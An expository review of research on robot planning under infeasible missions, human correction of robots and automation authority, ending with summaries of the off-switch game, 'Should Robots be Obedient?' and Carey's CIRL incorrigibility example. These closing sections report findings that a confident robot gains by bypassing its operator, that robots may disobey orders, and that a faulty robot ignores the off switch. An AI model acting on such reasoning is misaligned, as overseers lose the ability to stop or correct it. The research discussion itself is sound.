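People can also write down the exceptions they accept, as in the edit rules described earlier. In an example from *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction* (Kamale, Yu and Vasile, 2025), a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If it can't, the user accepts bread from the nearest bakery for a penalty of 5, ice cream from the nearest shop for a penalty of 7, or no ice cream for a penalty of 12.

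If the supermarket is closed, the robot can go to the bakery and the shop for a total penalty of 12. If the shop is closed too, it can bring only bread, for a penalty of 17. The list has no rule for leaving out the bread, so if the bakery is also closed, the planner reports that the mission is infeasible. With a priority order, the planner would have moved on to the next-best plan. Here the user has allowed no further relaxations, so the robot should halt.

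The penalties work less well than the list because the planner may relax the mission just to save distance, as with a small $\beta$ in Cai and colleagues' formula. In the experiments, distance and penalties count equally, so the planner drops the ice cream whenever the trip to the shop would add more than 5 units of distance. It also chooses the bakery over an open supermarket that is more than 5 units further away, even though the original task carries no penalty. A user who wants substitutes only when they are necessary could run a planner for the original mission first.

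The paper's main contribution is a faster planner. It uses A*, which explores routes in order of their cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come, whereas an ordinary search uses only the cost so far. The estimate lets the planner ignore unpromising routes. It is the distance to completion in the automaton that contains the mission and all its permitted relaxations, multiplied by a scaling factor. A larger factor speeds up the search but can make it miss the best plan.

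Kamale and colleagues tested the planner on a grid of 400 cells with a mission that included visiting places $b$ and $e$, which they had removed from the map. The robot could replace $b$ with $k$ for a penalty of 3 or with $j$ for a penalty of 5, and it could skip $e$ for a penalty of 2. With one arrangement of the places, the planner found the best plan in 92.6% less time and with 92.1% less memory than an uninformed search. With another, it saved 91.8% of the time and 90.4% of the memory, but its plan used $j$ instead of $k$ and had a total cost 16 above the optimum.

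This error is fairly harmless because the paper proves that any plan the search returns satisfies the mission with its permitted relaxations. A poor search can give the user a worse option from the list, but never one outside it.

The planner also ran on New York City's road network, with 378,040 nodes. On the most complex task with substitutes, it cut search time from 2,957 to 521 seconds, but the plan was 21% worse. On the simplest, it cut the time from 147 to 114 seconds and the plan was no worse. The penalties in these tests were 3 and 5, while the route distances exceeded 20,000. The user's preferences therefore determined which options were permitted, but distance must have decided nearly every choice among them.

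A list like this covers tasks but not the routes between them. Permission to buy bread at the bakery doesn't limit which streets the robot may use to get there, so the hospital would still need its corridor ban.

### When the right order depends on the situation

Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, object to priority orders in general because they think a fixed order "prevents context-dependent tradeoffs among requirements". For example, a car should usually stay out of the emergency lane even if that takes a few seconds longer, but not when a truck is about to hit it from behind.

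Their method has two stages. Each negotiable rule $\varphi$ has a robustness $\rho_\varphi$, as in the earlier example of ward A's desk, and a relaxation $\delta_\varphi$, the amount by which a plan may miss it. The first stage finds the smallest total relaxation that allows any plan at all:

$$\Delta_{\min}=\min\sum_{\varphi}\delta_\varphi\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho_\varphi\ge-\delta_\varphi,\;\;\delta_\varphi\ge 0$$

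The non-negotiable rules stay in force throughout. The second stage allows a total relaxation of up to $\Delta_{\min}+\alpha$ and uses the extra allowance to reduce risk. It calculates the risk to every other road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity and the road user's vulnerability. It keeps these risks separate and looks for Pareto-optimal plans, meaning that no other plan lowers one risk without raising another.

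One of their two simulated scenarios shows why the extra room is useful. A car waits at a red light behind two others when an out-of-control vehicle approaches from the rear. Under the plan with the smallest relaxation, the car edges into the emergency lane just far enough to make the rules compatible. After the second stage, it accelerates and steers further into the lane to get out of the way quickly, which is safer even though it breaks the traffic rule by more than necessary.

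Supporters of priority orders can reply that the context should be written into the rules. The lexicographic vehicle planner has a rule that requires the car to slow down and move aside only when an ambulance is close, and this rule ranks above staying in the lane. A similar rule could open the emergency lane when a rear collision is imminent. The severity levels also allow some trade-offs within the fixed order, because people choose in advance which differences are too small to matter. If exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h falls into the same level, the two plans tie on that rule and a lower-ranked rule decides between them.

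This reply works for situations that somebody foresaw. Even according to the lexicographic paper, writing a rule for every combination of conflicts is often intractable, so Wu and Lyu's objection still applies to the rest. Their alternative, however, allows a lot to be relaxed. In their other scenario, a car enters an intersection with an ambulance behind it when a pedestrian steps into the road. The only non-negotiable rule is to stay within the drivable area. The rules to keep 2 metres from the pedestrian and 2 metres from the ambulance are both negotiable. The extra allowance $\alpha$ is 4. If the relaxations are in metres, as the formulas suggest, the allowance alone is enough to reduce both distances to zero.

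In the simulation, the car behaves sensibly, turning gradually left as it slows down. But the risk estimate, rather than the bound, protects the pedestrian. Several Pareto-optimal plans may also divide the risk differently between the pedestrian and the ambulance. The controller picks the plan closest to what an ordinary controller would do, so no person has decided how much risk to the pedestrian is acceptable for the ambulance's sake.

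Engineers could combine the two approaches by requiring every plan to keep at least a smaller distance, say 1 metre, from any pedestrian and letting the Pareto search choose among the plans that remain. Two scenarios are too few to tell how often the search would find a better plan than a well-written priority order.

### A safety rule nobody wrote down

Suppose everyone on the wards knows to keep the lift free whenever the resuscitation team is on call, but nobody has told the engineers. The robot takes the lift under either an infinite penalty on the corridor or a priority order. Cai and colleagues' theorem still holds, since the robot has kept every hard constraint in the specification, but the team may find the lift occupied.

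A list of prohibitions allows anything its writers forgot to prohibit, which a list of permissions would rule out. If the robot may use only substitute routes that staff have approved, somebody has to consider the lift before the robot can take it, and that person may well think of the resuscitation team. However, the robot also halts more often, sometimes because nobody has approved a harmless route.

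### Small relaxations that add up

Limiting each relaxation does not limit their total. Suppose the hospital allows every delivery to be 15 minutes late, and the robot's schedule sets each deadline relative to the actual time of the previous delivery. The eighth delivery could then be two hours behind the original schedule, even though every delay was within the limit.

Planners that start afresh at short intervals are especially prone to this. Wu and Lyu's controller computes a new minimum relaxation in every control cycle and adds the same allowance each time. If a cycle lasts one of the simulation's 0.2-second time steps, the controller adds the allowance 300 times a minute. It also measures each new minimum from the car's current position, so if the car has entered the emergency lane, the next calculation starts from there.

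One remedy is a running total. If $\Delta_k$ is the relaxation in cycle $k$, the robot must also satisfy

$$\sum_k \Delta_k\le B$$

for the mission as a whole, and halt or ask for a new allowance when it reaches $B$. For the hospital, $B$ might be 30 minutes of lateness per round. A total for each round still does not reveal that the robot has taken the lift every day for a month. By then the hospital has in effect a new delivery schedule, and someone should decide whether to keep it.

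### When every plan breaks a hard constraint

At 9:50, the hospital extends the isolation area, and the robot is inside the new part. Staying breaks the ban, and so does every route out, because each begins inside the area. Every option has an infinite penalty, so the planner cannot rank a ten-second exit above an hour-long stay. Cai and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that the hard part is always feasible. They write that if it is not, the robot has failed its task.

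When every plan breaks the top rule, a priority order can still rank them if it measures how badly each one breaks it. In the tests of the lexicographic vehicle planner, the collision rule had only two levels, satisfied or broken. If a collision is unavoidable, a scrape and a head-on crash count as equal under that rule, so the choice between them depends on rules about distance and lane-keeping. According to the paper, engineers can choose other levels, and they probably should use more than two for collisions.

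People could also write an instruction for when a hard constraint is already broken. The hospital might tell the robot to stop at once and call a nurse, since driving out could carry an infection into the main corridor. The ban is still a hard constraint, because the instruction never allows the robot to enter the area to finish a delivery.

### Choosing with a learned score

Rules and penalties both require someone to think of the relevant cases beforehand. A model trained on people's judgements might fill the gaps. Suppose the main corridor and the lift are closed, and the robot could reach the wards through either the isolation corridor or the kitchen's staff entrance, both of which are restricted. The model gives the isolation corridor a "commonsense" score of 0.2 and the kitchen 0.8, so the robot goes through the kitchen. Many people would agree with this choice, and the model could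 even have learned the unwritten rule about the resuscitation team.

The score alone does not bound the relaxation, because if the two areas scored 0.05 and 0.1, the robot would still enter the higher-scoring one. A minimum score would help, but it would limit the model's estimate rather than the robot's actions, and that estimate can be high but wrong. There is some reason for caution, since the vision-language planners described earlier seldom held back or asked when they should have without special prompting.

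It is safer to use a learned score to rank options that people have already approved. Wu and Lyu suggest something similar as future work, with a learned policy choosing among the Pareto-optimal plans. All of those plans respect the non-negotiable rules, which limits the damage a bad score could do. In their intersection scenario, the damage could still be severe, because the only such rule keeps the car on the road. In the hospital, the staff could approve the kitchen entrance and a service yard, leave the isolation corridor off the list, and let the model choose between the two approved options on the day.

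## What human correction involves, and how it fails

When a bound requires the robot to halt and ask, the operator can correct the goal, the robot's model of the world, or the plan. Each correction calls for a different response from the robot, and mistakes in each cause different kinds of damage.

| What the operator changes | Hospital example | What the robot should do next | What a mistaken correction leads to |
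|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "The linen can wait until this afternoon" | Check that this person may waive the requirement, then plan for the new mission | The robot reports success while ward B has no linen |
| Picture of the world | "The main corridor is clear again" | Update the map and plan under all the original requirements | The robot may break a rule while its records show that it kept it |
| Plan | "Go round by the service lift" | Check the route against the specification before taking it | The robot may break a requirement that the person had forgotten |

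People rarely specify whether a correction waives a rule or reflects new information. If a nurse tells a robot to use an isolation corridor that it is banned from entering, she may be lifting the ban, she may know that it no longer applies because the last infectious patient left this morning, or she may have forgotten the rule. A robot that treats every such order as a waiver will sometimes enter an area that the nurse never meant to open. It could ask her whether the corridor is still in isolation, which would remind her of the rule and let the robot update its map.

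### Negotiating a relaxation during the mission

Pike coordinates robots with human teammates. It is an executive, a program that carries out a plan and decides when each action starts. *Robust Execution of Plans for Human-Robot Teams* (Karpas, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extends Pike so that when a plan fails, it asks a person to relax a time limit instead of stopping with an error message.

In one example, a drone and a piloted helicopter look for a missing vehicle that could be at A, B or C. The drone searches A alone, the helicopter searches C alone, and they search B together. The flight from the base to B takes two to four minutes, and every other leg takes three to four. The pilot will wait at B for at most two minutes.

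Pike uses these ranges before anything goes wrong. If the pilot flies to B first, she arrives within four minutes, but a drone that started with A would take six to eight, so Pike sends the drone straight to B. If she starts with C, the drone can start with A, because both will then reach B between minutes 6 and 8, and she will wait at most two minutes.

The pilot starts with C, gets there in three minutes and will reach B between minutes 6 and 7. A storm that nobody had modelled slows the drone, which takes six minutes to reach A. It will arrive at B between minutes 9 and 10, so the pilot's wait $w$ lies in the range

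$$9-7\;\le\;w\;\le\;10-6$$

or two to four minutes. A slow helicopter and a fast drone could still meet in time, but Pike can no longer guarantee it. It then runs a relaxation algorithm with three steps:

1. The algorithm finds the conflict, a set of time constraints that cannot all hold. Here it consists of the flight times and the pilot's two-minute limit.
2. It computes the best relaxation that resolves the conflict. People state beforehand which limits may change and how much they mind each change. The pilot's limit is the only requirement that can change here, and it has to rise to four minutes to cover the longest possible wait.
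3. It presents this change and asks for approval. If the pilot agrees, Pike continues with the revised plan. If she refuses and sets a maximum of three minutes, the algorithm records her answer as a new conflict and returns to the second step.

Every later proposal complies with the refusal, a safeguard that Kato and colleagues' assembly robot lacked. But a refusal leaves fewer options. If only the pilot's limit may change and she allows three minutes, the algorithm finds that no relaxation exists. The drone then has to halt unless she changes something the algorithm did not propose, such as the requirement to search B together.

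People may also allow the algorithm to narrow the range of a flight time. If it assumed that the drone's last leg takes exactly three minutes and the helicopter's exactly four, the wait would be two minutes, which meets the original limit. The pilot could slow down so that her leg takes four minutes, but nobody can guarantee that a drone will take exactly three in a storm.

The four-minute proposal has the same problem. It assumes that the drone's next leg will take the usual three to four minutes, although the last one took six. If the storm slows this leg as much, the drone will arrive at minute 12, and a pilot who arrived at minute 6 will have waited six minutes. She may have better information about the weather than Pike has, but the dialogue lets her only approve the proposal or add a requirement. She would need to correct the assumed travel time, but the request is about the goal.

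Karpas and colleagues mention graphical and natural-language interfaces but "simply assume that some form of interaction is possible". This is a large assumption in their example. When the drone reaches A at minute 6, the helicopter may be just arriving at B, so the pilot could receive the question while flying into a search area. The example ends by assuming that she agrees.

### Learning which violations a person minds least

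Pike needs to know in advance how much people mind each change. Other methods work this out from their answers. In 2018, Andersson and Dimarogonas, in *Human in the Loop Least Violating Robot Control Synthesis*, reduced the preference to a single number $h$ between 0 and 1. Their planner scores a plan by its hybrid distance:

$$d_h=h\,d_c+(1-h)\,d_d$$

Here $d_c$ is the time by which the plan overruns its deadlines, and $d_d$ is the time it spends breaking rules that have no deadline, such as a ban on entering an area. The planner shows the person the plan with the lowest score. The person can approve it, ask for less lateness or less rule-breaking, or abort because both are too large. If the person asks for a change, the planner adjusts $h$ in small steps until a different plan has the lowest score.

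In a simulation, a robot had to avoid area $a$ and reach area $b$ within 0.01 seconds, which was impossible. With $h=0.5$, the planner proposed a path that arrived 0.09 seconds late and spent 0.036 seconds in $a$. A request for less rule-breaking lowered $h$ to 0.34, and the new path avoided $a$ but arrived 0.16 seconds late. A request for less lateness raised $h$ to 0.55, and the path then arrived 0.067 seconds late and spent 0.067 seconds in $a$. The search took 47 milliseconds, so a person would hardly notice the wait. The case study had no human participants, so it shows how the planner responds to the possible requests but not whether people would choose well among them.

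In the hospital example, the method could propose a dangerous route first. Suppose the robot needs two minutes to cross the isolation corridor, and only the medicine matters. With $h=0.5$, the forbidden corridor scores 1 and the lift, which would make the delivery twelve minutes late, scores 6. The planner would show the nurse the corridor first, and would offer the lift only once $h$ had fallen to 0.14.

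Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, exclude some rules from the negotiation. Their robot learns how strongly the operator cares about the soft constraints, while the hard ones hold whatever the operator does. This protection extends to direct steering. The robot's movement is

$$u=u_r+\kappa\,u_h$$

where $u_r$ is the robot's own control signal, $u_h$ is the person's, and $\kappa$ is a factor between 0 and 1. The controller sets $\kappa$ so that no human input can bring the robot into a state from which it can no longer satisfy the hard constraints. A nurse who tried to steer the hospital robot into the isolation corridor would find that it stopped responding to her. That is useful if she has forgotten the ban. If the ban is out of date, she has to get the specification changed first.

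#### What people chose when they saw the alternatives

A user study in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on how people treat their own rules. On the map of a simulated factory, 31 participants drew traffic rules for a transport robot, marking roads with a direction, areas to avoid and zones with a speed limit. Each participant drew between 10 and 38 rules, with an average of 21.

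The program then showed each participant up to 20 pairs of routes for the robot's tasks, one of them the best so far and the other an alternative. The screen displayed how long each route took, listed the prohibitions and speed limits it broke and highlighted them on the map. Every choice limits what the rules can be worth to that person. If $t$ is a route's duration, $\phi$ counts how often it breaks each rule and $w$ contains the unknown weights in seconds, choosing route 1 over route 2 implies

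$$\phi_1\cdot w+t_1\;\le\;\phi_2\cdot w+t_2$$

For example, a participant might choose a 70-second route that breaks one rule once over a 100-second route that breaks none. Keeping that rule is then worth at most 30 seconds to them. After the last choice, the program uses the largest weights consistent with all the answers, so it relaxes the rules cautiously.

Thirty of the 31 participants accepted at least one alternative, and on average they did so in 44% of the choices. Their rules initially made the tasks take 1.81 times as long as they would have without rules, and 1.55 times as long after the choices. Participants who had written more rules tended to accept more alternatives, but this pattern did not hold among the ten who had used the system before. Wilde and colleagues conclude that users often do not realise how their rules will affect the robot's performance.

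The results support showing people the consequences of their rules, but they are weaker evidence about infeasible missions. The robot in this study could follow all the rules and relaxed them only to save time. Participants were told that it would avoid obstacles regardless, so breaking a rule endangered nobody. Most participants belonged to an engineering faculty, and they answered at a desk, without an alarm or a waiting patient. Almost half also wanted to edit their rules during the process, which the program did not allow.

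The program also applies what it learns from one task to all the others, so a participant's choice about one route can change routes the participant never sees. In a hospital, a nurse who accepts a shortcut for urgent medicine might also allow it for the laundry run. Limiting her approval to named deliveries would prevent this.

### Consent, veto and reporting afterwards

A robot that has found an acceptable relaxation of its constraints may have one of three levels of authority to use it. Under management by consent, it acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it announces its planned action and proceeds unless a person vetoes it within a time limit. At the highest level, it acts and reports afterwards.

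The grades differ most when nobody answers. Under consent, the robot stays where it is, which is how the backlog of requests in San Francisco left cars standing at dark intersections. Under exception, it goes ahead. A 30-second veto window might suit the hospital's lift, because after a late veto the robot only has to come back, but not the isolation corridor, which the robot would enter if someone overlooked the message.

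Pilots have long worked with automation of this kind. *Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time pressure and workload were high or the task was less critical. Of the pilots, 78.2% had at some point been surprised by what the automation did.

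Consent protects against a bad action only if the person notices what is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. Pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were worst at noticing faults in how the automation carried out an instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected.

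A nurse in the hospital could easily make this kind of mistake by approving the proposal "take the service lift to ward A" without noticing that the plan also drops the linen and the meals. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback from the system and to how hard it was to predict what it would do next. A proposal that lists the dropped deliveries would help with both.

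#### Experiments with several drones

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell studied a veto in a military simulation. Twelve participants, recruited for their experience with drones, aircraft or the military, each supervised four drones that had to destroy targets within set time windows. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes, then completed two 30-minute sessions.

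The experiment compared four levels of support. The lowest showed the schedule as a text table, and the next as a coloured timeline. A third level also pointed out busy periods and recommended changes. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so the operator could veto it.

Operators with the veto showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does without checking it enough. They did best on several performance measures, but their drones destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. The recommendations led operators who could also ask for later time windows to fixate on perfecting the schedule.

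None of the four levels required consent, so this experiment cannot show whether consent is better than a veto. Cummings and Mitchell summarise two earlier studies by Ruff and colleagues that compared them, with operators supervising up to four drones. Consent had clear advantages over manual control. In the first study, it also gave the best performance and situational awareness, but the second found no difference. Both studies applied the same level of authority to everything the drones did, from steering to weapons, so it is hard to tell where asking for consent helped.

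The evidence therefore does not support using one grade for all decisions. Consent fails when people approve plans they have not understood, and a veto fails when they do not check the plan in time. More time and a clearer display would help with both, but operators who supervise several machines often lack the time.

A robot that acts on its own can also make its operator less able to step in. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which the operator and the machine conflicted over control. Operators kept on with what they were already doing and focused on it so narrowly that they missed other information. An operator in this state may therefore not read a report that arrives after the robot has changed its plan.

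### When the robot asks about a fact

Some requests concern only the robot's model of its environment. *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* tests such a dialogue with a simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. The robot's model includes three modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but not how they connect. A person tells the robot that Kibo connects to Harmony and asks it to go from Kibo to Columbus. The planner finds no route because the model still has no connection to Columbus.

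The program then adds one possible connection at a time to a copy of its map and tests whether the mission becomes feasible. If it does, the program asks the person whether that connection exists. It first asked whether Kibo connects to Columbus, and the person said no. It then asked whether Harmony connects to Columbus. The person said yes, and the robot flew to Columbus through Harmony. Finding and wording the two questions took about ten seconds in total, not counting the person's replies.

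The original goal stays intact, and the person doesn't need to know temporal logic. But the demonstration is small. It covers three scenarios and a vocabulary of 16 words, reports no participants, and can repair a map only when a single connection is missing.

The program asks only questions to which a "yes" makes the mission feasible. It goes through the possible connections in the order they are stored, without estimating which is most likely. A distracted astronaut who answered "yes" to the first question would add a nonexistent passage to the robot's map. In the space station, the robot would presumably discover the error when it met a wall, but other false answers are harder for a robot to detect.

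#### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

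The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, four of them before the agent had answered.

The agent's correction gave the car false information but left the rule about school buses in force. The agent did not revise the car's mission or permit it to break the law. Given that information, driving on was consistent with the rule. A planner that treated the rule as a hard constraint would also have driven on, because a hard constraint offers no protection if the robot's information wrongly indicates that it does not apply.

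The prompt also combined two facts, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus without active signals. Separate questions would have required the agent to look for both. A "yes" followed by a "no" would then have identified which observation the car should check again.

A car can also limit how much a single answer changes its belief. Assume, with invented figures, that its cameras make it 90% sure that it has stopped for a school bus with active signals, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still

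$$\frac{0.9\times0.05}{0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.95}\approx 0.32$$

A car that drove on would take a one-in-three risk of passing children boarding. A second "No" from another agent would reduce that risk to about 2%, but only if the two agents err independently. If both see the same blurred image, the second answer lowers the risk much less.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the incident or why the agent answered as they did. The incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, when a federal inquiry into its cars passing school buses was already under way. Austin's school district has counted at least 19 violations around its buses, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB's investigation now includes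 a further case from 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

Investigators can't calculate an error rate from one wrong answer without knowing how many questions agents answer, and every company refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often its agents step in. The case does show that halting for human correction can still lead to the violation that the halt was meant to prevent.

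### What a request has to show

A good request makes it easy to see what is wrong with the robot's proposal. For the hospital robot, it might read: "The main corridor has been blocked since 9:52 (photo attached). I propose taking the service lift, which would get the medicine to ward A at 10:12, twelve minutes late. I would not deliver the linen for B or the meals for C. My route avoids the isolation corridor, which is prohibited. Please answer by 9:58; otherwise I will stay here." The operator can correct the goal by accepting the delay, the map by reporting that the corridor is clear, or the plan by suggesting another route.

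Besides explaining which requirements conflict, this message gives the evidence for the blockage and says what the robot will do if nobody replies. It also lists what the plan leaves out, because the Boeing pilots' mistakes suggest that people will otherwise miss these omissions. The robot should add how sure it is, in a form the operator cannot overlook. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators treated all probabilities alike when the display did not show uncertainty visually.

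**Workload.** Someone who answers for many robots has little time for each message and may know nothing about the place where the robot is. Shorter requests help, but they can omit too much, as in Austin, where the prompt took a second to read and left out why the car had stopped. Fewer requests would also help, if robots could judge when they need an answer. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robot manipulation, lists intervention triggered by a robot's own uncertainty among the methods that are still immature.

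An operator who sees only the robot's camera feed can be misled by the same glare or obstruction as the robot, whereas a person standing in the hospital corridor can look behind the trolley that blocks it. Remote operators need several camera angles and a short recording, since a single frame may show a flashing light while it is off. They also need a way to answer "I can't tell". If they can only answer "yes" or "no", they have to guess when they are unsure, and the robot will treat the guess as fact.

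**Delay.** School Bus Fleet reports that the delay on the connection between vehicles and remote agents varies widely, and that each company decides for itself how much delay counts as a safety risk. The agent's thinking time adds to this delay. A correct answer can become false before the robot acts on it, for instance if a bus driver switches on the signals just after the agent has looked. The robot should therefore attach a time to the image it sends and discard answers that arrive too late. An answer about a bus's lights is valid for a few seconds, while permission to bring the linen this afternoon is still useful after waiting in a queue.

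## When waiting for a person is the better decision

Even if the hospital robot's request is well written, waiting at the blockage for an answer delays the medicine, and a nurse has to interrupt her work to give an answer that may be wrong. The robot could avoid this by taking the lift without asking, but the nurse might have refused to allow that.

Suppose that no earlier agreement covers today's delay. The robot estimates a probability $p$ that the operator would endorse the lift if she saw the situation correctly. In this invented example, taking the lift is worth 10 if she would endorse it and −20 if she would not, perhaps because the resuscitation team needs it. Waiting for an answer costs 3, and a refused plan is worth 0. Proceeding without asking is then worth

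$$10p-20(1-p)=30p-20$$

An operator who never makes mistakes approves the plan only when it is worth 10, so asking her is worth $10p-3$. Proceeding without asking is worth the same at $p=0.85$ and more when $p$ is higher.

If the operator errs 10% of the time in either direction, she refuses a tenth of the good plans and approves a tenth of the bad ones. Asking her is worth

$$0.9\times10p-0.1\times20(1-p)-3=11p-5$$

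and the threshold falls to about 0.79.

| Probability of endorsement | Take the lift without asking | Ask a faultless operator | Ask an operator who errs 10% of the time | Drop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −14 | −1 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |

A robot that expects a refusal can also drop the plan without asking and avoid the wait (last column). This is the best choice below $p=0.3$ with a faultless operator and below about 0.45 with the erring one. When the operator is unreliable, a fairly confident robot therefore has more reason to proceed without asking, and a doubtful one has more reason to give up.

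Asking the operator is better than proceeding when the expected harm she prevents, $20(1-p)$, is greater than the loss from waiting. The benefit of 10 doesn't affect the 0.85 threshold, because with a faultless operator the robot gets that benefit whether it asks or proceeds. If a queue of other robots doubles the loss from waiting to 6, the threshold drops to 0.7.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must work out why. The right repair adds 1 to the robot's total penalty, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. A simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. With these values, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than about 59% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 82%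 if the penalty for a question is only 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar comparison to explain why a robot might let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action with some utility $U$ for the person. It can act without asking her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

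The argument for waiting has four premises:

- The robot's only aim is to maximise the person's utility.
- The robot is unsure whether $U$ is positive or negative.
- The person knows $U$ and stops the robot exactly when $U$ is negative.
- Waiting is free. The paper does not state this as a premise, but its payoffs imply it, since the action is worth the same $U$ whether or not the robot waited.

If the person lets the robot go ahead, the action must be good for her. If she stops it, the action must be bad for her, and the robot is better off not doing it. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones, and its advantage over the best alternative is

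$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

The advantage is strictly positive whenever the robot assigns nonzero probability to both signs of $U$. For the lift, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $10p$ and $20(1-p)$. At $p=0.9$, waiting without a penalty is worth 9 and proceeding is worth 7, so even a confident robot gains 2 by deferring. In the hospital, the penalty for waiting is 3, which exceeds that gain, so the robot in the table proceeds at 0.9. The gain is largest at $p=2/3$, where it is about 6.7. If the penalty is larger than that, asking is never the best choice.

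Waiting loses its advantage if the robot treats the switch as a chance event, like lightning, because a press then gives it no information about $U$. Waiting yields a mixture of $U$ and 0, which is never better than immediately choosing the better of the two. A robot that is certain about $U$ also gains nothing from waiting, because the person cannot tell it anything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot should wait only if the person never errs. If she might err, it does better by bypassing her, and it will reach this conclusion even if its certainty is mistaken.

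Their example of a person who errs is a toddler riding alone in a driverless car. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting becomes

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

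Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply it rises as the action gets better for her. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

A designer could make a robot more willing to defer by programming it to be less sure than its evidence warrants. But the robot would then be less useful, and in the paper's simulations this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

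The person may also have information that the robot does not know she has. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which a robot of this kind never continues when a vigilant person would have stopped it. One is that the robot knows what the person has observed. For example, a nurse who has just seen the resuscitation team run towards the lift may order a stop that a robot with only its own camera cannot explain.

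### When a robot should obey an order it disagrees with

The person in the off-switch game can only allow or stop an action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), she gives orders, which the robot may refuse. The robot uses her orders to estimate how much she values different features of an outcome, such as speed and safety, then takes the action that scores best under that estimate.

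If a robot's model of her is right and it makes the best use of this evidence, it does at least as well on average as a robot that follows every order. It does better unless she always gives the best order, and to do so it must sometimes disobey. When she errs more often, the robot can gain more by disobeying in the long run, but her orders reveal less about what she wants, so it learns more slowly.

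The main objection is that the robot's model may leave out something the person giving the orders cares about. Suppose a hospital robot considers only speed and the number of deliveries, and that one of its three routes is good on both measures, one is middling and one is poor. A nurse orders the middling route because it avoids a room where a patient is dying. No weighting of speed and deliveries makes that route the best, so the robot will treat her order as a mistake every time she gives it.

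In the paper's simulations, robots whose models were missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

The paper also proposes a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone would have led it to obey. If the model is adequate and the estimation method is suitable, the estimate should almost always lead to obedience. If it often does not, the robot keeps obeying orders. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but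 that for now they should err on the side of obedience.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends the objection to stop orders. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's preferences from her behaviour. In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's reward function. In half of all cases, one action has a value of −50 for the person, which the faulty robot counts as a gain. It then takes that action whatever she orders and ignores the off switch. This happens in only 5% of games, but it makes her average result negative whatever she does.

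If the robot instead has a separate rule that it must always obey a stop order, she can order the safe action and stop the robot if it does something else, which raises her average result to 0.9. The rule fails if the robot can find a route on which the switch does not work. Even so, Carey argues that engineers are more likely to get one small, verified module right than a complete model of what people want.

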